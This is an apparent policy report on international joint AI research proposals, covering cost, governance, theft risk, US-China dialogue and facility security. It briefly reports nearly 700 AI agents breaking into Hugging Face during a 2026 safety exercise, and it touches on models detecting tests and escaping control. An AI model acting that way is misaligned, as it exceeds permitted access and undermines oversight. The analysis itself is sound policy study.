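Any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project with an initial coalition. They want many countries to join the ban but would keep the research staff small, because each additional researcher could leak information. Members would first receive scientific results like those of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and later a share of the wealth from general-purpose systems. Staff would check each product for dangers before releasing it and vet research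 before sharing it with other researchers, including those from member states.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and no formula for contributions, and they set aside the question of whether states would agree to the ban. Because MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced AI, its voting rule is arguably the most important part of the design. If MAGIC copied ITER's unanimity rule for major questions, any one government could block a release. If it copied CERN's simple majority, a group of small states could order a release over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country would be likely to accept those terms. If both held vetoes, the other members would have little more say than they have today.

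### A joint developer for states that cannot keep up alone

Abecassis and colleagues worry more about dependence than about extinction. They write for "bridge powers", states with real AI talent and computing power but too little of either to sustain frontier development alone. Such a state can buy American or Chinese systems and risk having its data copied or its service cut off, or it can avoid those systems and fall behind in its economy and defences. Backing a national company has not solved the problem so far. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* cites Mistral, the best-known French developer, whose chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France.

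The bridge powers would start with much less computing power than the United States or China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips on Epoch AI's list of large clusters, while China had 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited in machine learning either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. But the 87 include people who have left their home countries to work in the United States, and the project would still have to persuade them to return.

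Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership with a few core sites, rather than one per member, so that strong researchers could work near one another. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and would receive licensing rights in proportion. The member states would oversee the project and appointed managers would run it, which should avoid some of the long consensus-building that slowed earlier projects. Abecassis and colleagues do not say how the states would vote when they disagreed.

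The blueprint also leaves the founders to decide what happens to the models. The partnership might license them, run them centrally for members, publish them, or combine these approaches, and the blueprint assumes licensing only as an illustration. Central access would limit the spread of a dangerous capability far more than open publication would. Preventing that spread is not the blueprint's main purpose, and Abecassis and colleagues even count it as a benefit that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a technology from others.

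*Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a more definite legal form, the Joint Undertaking. The EU can set up such bodies to carry out its research programmes, under Article 187 of its Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers, already has this form. The Council of the EU can create a Joint Undertaking by regulation, so the founders would not have to wait for every national parliament to ratify a treaty. Member states would keep control, with two boards of experts alongside them. Membership would be tiered and open to the countries of the European Economic Area and to Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

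The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same organisation, calls for €30–35 billion over three years. Private investors could contribute if they passed a screening. One site would house the researchers, and one to five would house the computers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes that members divide the benefits through a system of shares. It estimates that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The founders of the European laboratory EFAI are considering the equivalent of about 11,400.

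### An allied programme led by Washington

Belfield points to the Joint Strike Fighter programme as a model, through which the United States and several allies developed the F-35 aircraft with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. He thinks CERN is the wrong model because frontier AI is far too useful to armies and spies for rivals to develop it together. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station brought rivals together because their work had little military use. He calls a joint project of the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

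US allies joined the F-35 programme in three tiers, which differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts, and how early it got its aircraft. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish firms made hundreds of the aircraft's parts. ITER's members have no power to remove Russia.

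Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for its delays and overruns. He puts its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that is closer to the cost of developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet.

An AI programme that followed this pattern would include countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield considers three ways for them to make decisions: by consensus, by simple majority with one vote each, or by a vote that gives larger contributors extra votes, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to refuse all three because it could be blocked or outvoted. He thinks it is more likely that the United States would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. The allies would have influence through the terms they negotiated before joining and by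 threatening to leave.

That threat has some force. Most of the companies that make advanced chips and chip-making machines are in the Netherlands and East Asia, so allies could slow an American project by withholding their help. But the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence, and Belfield doubts they would go very far against it.

Governments, technology companies and large investors would share the cost. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and buy a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Belfield expects such a decision every one or two years. If the programme succeeded, chipmakers could offer it their best products first and eventually sell them to nobody else. Private developers would then have to join it or work on smaller models. This could produce something close to MAGIC's monopoly without a law banning other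 projects.

Members could use the finished model by sending questions to central servers, or the programme could give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it there. Belfield compares transferring the weights to shipping reactor fuel from an enrichment plant to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes the arrangement sound safer than it would be, because a licensed company would hold the complete model and could copy it, whereas a power station cannot copy its fuel and would have to enrich it much further to make a bomb.

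Belfield also ranks an allied programme against a purely private one and a purely national one. The allied programme comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resisting misuse. It comes second for security, because a national project can vet its staff more strictly, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The ranking for peacefulness seems the most doubtful. He reasons that having many partners would make a surprise attack harder to plan, but China might well see a bloc of American allies with a monopoly on the best chips as a greater threat than one company.

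In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes merging the frontier efforts of many countries and companies into a single civilian project. It would start with the organisations that already build frontier models, whereas MAGIC would shut their work down and the project proposed by Abecassis and colleagues would compete with it. Brundage accepts that his idea still lacks a detailed plan.

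*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave AGI development with one or more companies and encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. Governments would set the rules and might partner with the companies. The main advantage would be speed, because shares and company law already exist. But a country with a small holding would get dividends, very little control and no particular right to use the model.

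### A safety institute that trains no frontier models

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project is the closest in spirit to CERN. It would have its own computers and engineers, borrow advanced models from their developers, and recruit leading researchers to study how to make such models reliable and harder to misuse. Because safety knowledge helps everyone, each company has a reason to leave the research to others, so governments would be funding work that the market tends to neglect. According to Chatham House, organisations in molecular biology and astronomy explicitly modelled themselves on CERN, which suggests that the design can work outside physics.

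Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, with wider membership later so that its findings are taken seriously everywhere. The project would publish what it learned about safety. Members would own its other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join. The proposal again has no voting rule, but this would matter less than in MAGIC because the project would have no powerful model of its own to release.

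The companies would hold a good deal of the power, since they could refuse to lend their models for fear that a borrower would copy or imitate them. To reduce this risk, Ho and colleagues would limit membership and divide up the information inside the institute. They also point out that the access researchers need depends on their work. Researchers can often test how a model behaves by sending it questions, but they need the weights to study its internal calculations, although an older and less sensitive model may do.

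This second kind of work has become easier since 2023 because strong open-weight models are now available to anyone. An institute could study their internals without a company's permission, but it would still need access to the newest closed models to study a dangerous ability before that ability became common.

Ho and colleagues also worry that the institute would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see new systems being built and may be able to change them. They suggest giving researchers posts in both places. That would help, but employees of competing companies, who have secrets to keep from each other, would then work in the same building.

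The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much cheaper kind of research body, with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. The scholars would develop basic concepts for governing AI, as RAND and others developed concepts such as deterrence for nuclear strategy. They would not need access to secret models, and they could not directly affect the companies' work.

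### What ten members would pay

Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Their estimate for the leading cluster of chips rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. The 2028 figures assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters.

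Suppose ten countries with a combined national income of $20 trillion shared the 2028 costs in proportion to income, roughly as CERN's members do. The largest has an economy about the size of Germany's.

| National income of each member | Number of members | Share of the cost for each | Training run | Cluster | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 trillion | 1 | 25% | $1.65 billion | $5.15 billion | $6.80 billion |
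| $4 trillion | 1 | 20% | $1.32 billion | $4.12 billion | $5.44 billion |
| $3 trillion | 1 | 15% | $0.99 billion | $3.09 billion | $4.08 billion |
| $2 trillion | 2 | 10% | $0.66 billion | $2.06 billion | $2.72 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3 | 5% | $0.33 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.36 billion |
| $0.5 trillion | 2 | 2.5% | $0.17 billion | $0.52 billion | $0.68 billion |

One cluster and one run come to $27.2 billion in total, or about 0.14% of the members' income. This total is slightly too high, because the figure for the run already includes part of the cost of its chips. CERN's members together contribute roughly $1.5 billion a year, so they would need about eighteen years to pay the same amount. At its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, Anthropic would spend $27.2 billion in about eight months.

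A developer also needs far more computing than the final run takes. A developer that carried out one $6.6 billion final run in a year would spend between $29 billion and $66 billion on research computing that year if final runs took 10% to 23% of the total, as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax. The ten members could cover that with 0.14–0.33% of their income, while most European members of NATO spend at least 2% on defence.

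So the ten could afford it if they wanted it badly enough. Abecassis and colleagues probably overstate the need to pool when they suggest that no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. The largest country in the table could pay the whole $66 billion with 1.3% of its income. That would be very hard to ask of voters, but it is far from a wartime economy. The argument for pooling is much stronger for the smaller members, since the same bill would take 13% of income for a country with an income of $0.5 trillion.

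The costs could turn out much higher. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method has significant limitations and mention that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. Belfield estimates that the leading cluster in 2028 could cost up to $100 billion. At that price, the largest member would pay $25 billion for the cluster alone. The members would also need the US government to let them buy the chips.

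### Falling behind the companies

A joint developer with enough money could still fall behind, and its models would have to be better than those its members can get for free. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in cyber capabilities, so if a facility lagged by a year, its members could have spent billions on models weaker than the free ones. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes how quickly open models catch up as the main thing keeping advanced AI within reach of second-tier states.

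Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models may not stay available. Governments in the leading countries could forbid publication once models became dangerous enough, and some licences already exclude important uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, excludes most military work. This is a good argument for having an alternative ready. But keeping one ready is expensive because the team has to keep training models. If it stopped for two years to save money, it would quickly lose its skills and staff.

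They also argue that the partnership could succeed with less money by choosing promising research that the companies neglect. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. It is less clear that anyone can stay close this way, because when a small developer finds a better method, the large ones can often adopt it and have more chips to use it on.

### Slow decisions and another competitor

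International projects take a long time to set up. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert counts almost four and a half years between the December 1949 speech proposing a shared European laboratory and the ratification of CERN's Convention. An equally long period ending in October 2026 would have begun in the spring of 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of that delay is avoidable. Eleven countries had signed an initial agreement a little over two years after the speech, and they were looking at sites before the treaty was finished. The Centre for Future Generations would shorten the process by using existing EU law, and Belfield would do so by letting one government decide. But an EU body is harder to share with countries outside the EU, and a US-controlled programme does little for a state that wants to depend less on the US.

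A joint developer also adds a competitor to a race that many supporters of joint development already consider too fast. Abecassis and colleagues answer that a public project has no shareholders to please, so it could take more care and perhaps shame others into doing the same. Ho and colleagues suggest that a capable neutral group might calm a race between great powers, because falling behind would then matter less. But the bridge powers' project is hard to see as neutral, because Abecassis and colleagues promise its members stronger armed forces and more bargaining power against the United States and China.

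To avoid adding another competitor, MAGIC would close the other AI projects, Brundage's proposal would merge them, and Belfield's would gradually absorb them. All three would need the agreement of the current leaders in AI, who have the least to gain from joining.

### Inspectors instead of researchers

States might do better to inspect AI developers than to build a shared research facility. A facility controls only its own work, while inspectors could visit any developer whose government had agreed to admit them. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to carry out inspections, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspection would also cost far less than a frontier cluster, and rivals could accept it without letting each other's scientists into their laboratories.

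Inspectors would need reliable ways to check what a developer had done, though, and many of these do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines international proposals, including those of Belfield and of Ho and colleagues, and finds that they depend on technology that governments cannot yet rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. States would also have to agree on verification, and Ho and colleagues note that they often fail to do so, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention.

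In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier puts research first because regulators need findings about risk before they can write sensible rules. Those rules then raise new questions for researchers. He thinks an international body would do this research better than a national one, but he stresses that CERN began under unusual conditions.

The two kinds of institution can support each other, since somebody has to develop the tests that inspectors would use. The need for those tests is a reason to set up something like the AI Safety Project, but it gives states little reason to train another frontier model.

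### What the European Union has set up

European politicians have used the CERN name for much more limited plans than these proposals describe. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that governments and companies would jointly fund. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, reported that experts welcomed the plan but some doubted it would be enough to make Europe a leader. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027 and put the EU's commitments at over €20 billion.

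Five such gigafactories would have several times as many chips as the G7 countries outside the United States had in October 2025. A joint developer could make good use of them, but a gigafactory mainly supplies computing time. It does not have to employ researchers from the member states, give them a common goal, or set rules on what they may take away.

The Commission's other initiative is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which began as a pilot in November 2025. It is a virtual institute that coordinates computing, data, training and funding for scientists who develop or use AI. The scientists stay at their own universities and laboratories.

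Critics deny that any of this resembles CERN. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by the news service Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN's founding. CERN began, it says, when twelve countries accepted that none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone, pooled their resources, and bound themselves by a treaty.

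The criticism of the name is fair. CERN has a site, a staff, a guaranteed income and a Council whose decisions bind its members, while RAISE and the gigafactories spread their resources over many places. They may still be good policy, since many scientists need computing time more than they need a new institution, and a treaty would have taken years. For controlling dangerous models, however, the features they lack are the important ones, because a virtual institute has no site of its own to secure.

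### Where the idea stands in 2026

EFAI has gone further than the Commission's schemes, because governments founded it to do research together. At its launch, Ursula von der Leyen complained about the United States as well as China, which showed how far Europe has moved from Belfield's allied programme.

CERN's own AI strategy for 2026–2030 centres on particle physics, and its October 2026 partnership with Mistral is for a physics model. The partnership creates no shared facility of the kind described here, and CERN itself is not becoming an AI developer.

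China has proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the organisation's design is still taking shape, and a second centre of AI governance is forming around it. Nothing settled so far commits it to building a laboratory or sharing models. It could still attract some of the states that a Western project would want as members, which would make a single worldwide body like MAGIC harder to create.

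Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is probably the AI industry's best-known supporter of a shared project. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he again spoke of an international equivalent of CERN, where the world's best scientists would take the last steps towards AGI together. DeepMind and its competitors would all have to bring their own models and staff into such a project.

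## Which research rival states could share

Proposals for a shared facility differ on which countries to admit. MAGIC would admit any country, while Belfield would exclude China because frontier AI is too useful to armies and spies. Part of the difference is about proliferation, since joint research might limit the spread of dangerous capabilities or increase it, depending on who takes part and what they work on.

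### Why pooling might keep a capability in fewer hands

A thief needs only one copy of a model, so each additional frontier project raises the chance of a successful theft. Suppose that five states each run one project, and that each project has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single joint project with the same protection would reduce that to 5%.

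Pooling lowers the risk of theft only if the five national projects close. If they continue alongside the joint one, there are six places to steal from and the chance of a theft rises to about 26%. The joint project might also be easier to steal from, since it would employ people from five countries, some of whom might report to their own governments. If the national projects do close, on these figures pooling still lowers the risk unless the joint project's chance of a theft exceeds 23%, though a thief would probably get a better model.

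Members would also pay for security only once, since a hardened building and specially checked equipment cost roughly the same whether one state uses them or ten. The larger gain is probably better security, because a small state with its own project would be tempted to economise on protection, and thieves can choose the weakest target. Vetting, however, gets harder with every member, because each country keeps its own records and has its own idea of who is a risk.

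A state that can use a good model through the facility has less reason to build its own, especially if it could barely afford to. Intelsat and India's reactor show that access does not always have this effect.

### Why it might do the opposite

People trained through joint research can take their skills elsewhere. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere, including American ones, benefited from the design, and China also gained experienced researchers.

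Safety research can also speed up everyone's AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful, which gives developers more reason to build them.

It is hard to say how much a shared facility would add, because the two leading countries already share so much research. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Anyone can read those papers, but people working side by side would also exchange unpublished knowledge.

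### Allies and rivals

The arguments about savings on security and the offer of access remain fairly strong among allies, and know-how moving from one member to another does limited harm. Merging existing American and allied developers would reduce the number of projects, leaving fewer places to steal from. But most bridge powers have no frontier project to close, so a joint developer of their own would add one.

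The argument for pooling mostly fails for the United States and China. Each would keep its national project in case the other left or cheated, and neither needs the facility to use a strong model. They would save little on security, because each would want protection from the other inside the building as well as from thieves outside. The leading country would also see the transfer of know-how to the other as the main drawback of taking part. The two therefore have little reason to train frontier models together, but they could still share research on narrower questions.

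### Four risks of working with a rival

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from being set off without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental detonation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets.

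To find AI safety research with similar qualities, they look for four risks. The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It might also expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, the work might let a partner do deliberate damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software.

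They apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing a training run used. Evaluation means learning something new about a model, such as how well it can attack a computer network. This difference explains much of their ranking, because confirming a known fact seldom helps anyone build a better model. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification and could reveal properties the developers had not known about.

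Evaluation research is riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can be useful outside testing. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure their progress.

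Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a company's safety plan should contain or which accidents it must report. They mostly consist of what both sides already know. States can also agree on them and carry them out separately, without their scientists working together. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Its weakness is that the same tools can be used for almost any other AI work.

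| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Unlikely, except where a method uncovers unknown properties | Avoidable if the checks cover only facts both sides know | A real concern: chip designs and data-centre security | A hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal on subjects both sides understand | Little, unless they go into security detail | No direct harm, but states can bend standards in their own favour |
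| Infrastructure | Possible, though plenty of similar tools exist | Possible, but partners have the same tools and may notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase high scores | Possible through techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Serious for weapons and cyberattack, slight for bias or false content | Slight for shared test questions, greater when testers enter each other's systems |

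Bucknall and colleagues think rival states could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two areas, though they don't rule those out. Their reasoning is qualitative, and they all work at Western institutions, so they are partly guessing at what China would consider too sensitive. The case for protocols seems sound, although participants could skew standards in their own favor. The paper mentions telecommunications standards that Chinese participants pushed through an international body and that China then applied to foreign companies.

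Verification research has a stronger case for sharing than infrastructure research, although it does not look much safer in the table, because neither side can do it properly alone. Neither China nor the United States would have reason to trust a measuring device that only the other had designed.

A shared research facility would count as infrastructure under this scheme. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research and suggest using it to try out verification methods.

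### Checking what a data centre runs

Suppose the United States and China promise to tell each other about every training run above a certain size. Each declares its large data centres and the jobs they run, and scientists from both countries develop a way to check that a data centre runs only the declared jobs.

The host would first state how many chips of each type the building holds, how long each job runs and how much computing it uses. During a job, the machines would regularly save a record of their progress. The host would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Later the inspectors would pick a few records at random. A sealed computer, which both sides had examined, would check those records against their fingerprints and repeat the work between one record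 and the next. It would report only whether the results agreed.

The inspectors would also have to account for all of a data centre's computing capacity. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the declared jobs account for 90% of that, the other 10% is 10²⁵ operations, half of what it took to train GPT-4. Some chips are always idle or broken, so the inspectors would need a reliable way to tell an idle chip from one running an undeclared job, perhaps by measuring its electricity use.

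The host has to reveal where the building is, what chips it contains, and the size and timing of the jobs run there. It can keep the model weights, training data, code and customers' questions secret, because none of these leaves the sealed computer.

The inspectors would still learn things they shouldn't. Bucknall and colleagues mention the vulnerabilities of the installed hardware and the types of security system in the building. Rivals could also learn from the declarations. If a developer switched from hundreds of small jobs to one enormous one, they could guess that it had finished experimenting and begun training its next model. China would have to show how well its own chips perform, which would be useful to the American officials in charge of export controls. Sastry and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads among the ways to make AI development visible, but they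 warn that governing computing power could leak strategic and commercial information.

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. An agreement on data centres could likewise allow meters that record only the total amount of computing. To reassure the host that the meters weren't being used to spy, and the inspectors that the readings were accurate, the host could bring twenty identical meters and let the inspectors choose ten to take apart. Bucknall and colleagues also propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

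The two states could not use meters to find undeclared data centres, so they would need other evidence, such as satellite pictures or records of chip sales. The technology for metering declared data centres is also immature, which is a reason to do the research now. Scientists could start with a small cluster of older chips in a third country, running an open-weight model, so that no secrets would be on the machines. If rivals ever share a research facility, they seem much more likely to start with one like this than with a laboratory for frontier models.

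### Research to restrict

States have a serious argument for keeping some safety research from rivals altogether. If a state's lead protects it, sharing any research that narrows the lead is dangerous, even if the research is meant to improve safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took roughly this view in November 2026, when he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). A source told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that Washington also wanted to use its talks with Beijing to complain that Chinese developers were distilling American models. A government with that complaint is unlikely to let the same developers study its models closely.

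Bucknall and colleagues partly agree. They accept that some dual-use research could be dangerous enough for a state not to pursue it even alone.

This position is strongest for techniques that bring out a model's ability to attack networks or help make weapons, and for detailed accounts of how to defeat a particular safeguard, because a rival could use either directly. It is much weaker for a method that stops a model from copying itself or improving itself without human approval. A Chinese model that escaped control could do damage in America, so the United States would gain from China having the method, as long as explaining it revealed little else. The same reasoning lay behind the permissive action links. Often, though, one piece of research will contain both a useful safeguard and a hint about how to build a stronger model. Somebody will then have to decide whether the benefit of sharing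 the safeguard justifies revealing the hint, though export law may settle some cases first.

### What the safety institutes test together

Friendly governments have been testing models together since 2024. Their national institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. The founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

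The network's pilot exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with two software packages, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. The tests covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. Anyone could already download the model, and none of the subjects was secret, so the members needed little trust in one another. They could concentrate on why two institutes running the same test might get different results.

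The American and British institutes went further in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Their tests included cyberattack and biology, which are among the most sensitive subjects in the table. But the two countries have shared intelligence for decades, so their success doesn't show that rivals could do the same.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The outcomes were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks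 did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The two countries tried again during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House named the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump prefers that term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

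The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need an agreed threshold and probably some technical staff. He suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

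In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Triolo's threshold would cover the break-in, but Chan's might not. Bucknall and colleagues had already proposed that international protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident, so the channel fits one of the areas they considered most suitable.

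On 10 November Bessent went further and said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk depends on what they exchange. They would reveal little by comparing rules on when a company must test a model and who may approve its release. If they compared the tests themselves, they would soon be discussing techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities.

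Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verifying such a promise would be much harder than checking a data centre, because an observer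 would have to know how a commander had reached a decision.

Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The experts who spoke to VOA before the summit had not expected the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

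## Security inside the facility for people, computers and model weights

Any joint AI research would bring people from several states into a building that holds material their governments would like to have. People who look after medical and statistical records have long had a similar problem. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) describes how many of them used to send researchers a copy of the data but now more often have researchers analyse it inside a secure environment.

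Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes, the usual rules for these environments. They require whoever runs the service to judge whether the project is lawful and sensible, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the data could identify anyone, whether the setting prevents misuse and mistakes, and whether the results are safe to release.

### One researcher's visit

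Suppose a Finnish researcher wants to find out whether the facility's best model can detect when someone is testing it. If it can, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A researcher starts by submitting a plan that explains what she wants to learn and why a weaker model would not be enough. A health-data service would ask whether her project made good use of the data and served the public interest, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). An AI facility would also have to ask whether her results might help someone build a more dangerous model.

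The facility then checks the applicant's background. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five grades of vetting for staff at AI companies, from basic checks to interviews with the applicant and people who know her. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from several leading developers. Only people with the top grade could enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and even they would need a ​second person with them. Khan was not screened again before he stole the centrifuge designs. RAND (2024) proposes screening everyone with access to the weights again every six months.

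Once approved, she works at a terminal in a research sandbox, with no phone and no internet connection. She sends the model test questions and reads its answers, while the system logs everything she does. RAND recommends storing such logs where nobody can edit them. Security staff would read samples, and software would look for unusual patterns, adding up each user's sessions so that nobody could hide a large request by splitting it into many small ones. In a shared facility the logs would be sensitive, because anyone reading them could see what each country's researchers are interested in. The auditors should therefore come from more than one member state.

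After two months she wants to take home a chart, a short paper and the program that produced her results. All three go to the output check.

### What changes when the protected thing is a model

A reviewer of health research looks for results that could identify a patient, such as a table showing that one person in a small town has a rare disease. A reviewer of AI results has a much less clearly defined task, because a file might contain pieces of the weights, enough of the model's answers for a rival to train an imitation, or a valuable method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods. The Finnish researcher's program may therefore be riskier to release than her chart, and even if the reviewer withholds the program, she will remember how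 it works.

The main safeguard proposed is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people ever hold a complete method. This makes sense for a company, but in a shared facility it would remove much of the benefit of bringing researchers together.

"Safe data" hardly applies to a model. The UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* describes how one British service removes names, free text and any location smaller than a region before researchers see its records. Nobody can clean a model this way, because its abilities are spread across the weights and are often what the researcher came to study. Unless the operator offers an older or weaker model, the protection has to come from the other four Safes. According to LIMSWiki's *Five Safes*, the original framework had only those four, because it described access to very detailed data inside a secure environment.

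The Five Safes are meant to compensate for one another. *Using the Five Safes* gives the extreme case of a file that anyone can download. Its owner cannot control who uses it or where, so all the protection has to come from changes to the data itself. The same is true of published model weights, but developers have no way to make them harmless that is as dependable as deleting names from a table.

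### RAND's five security levels

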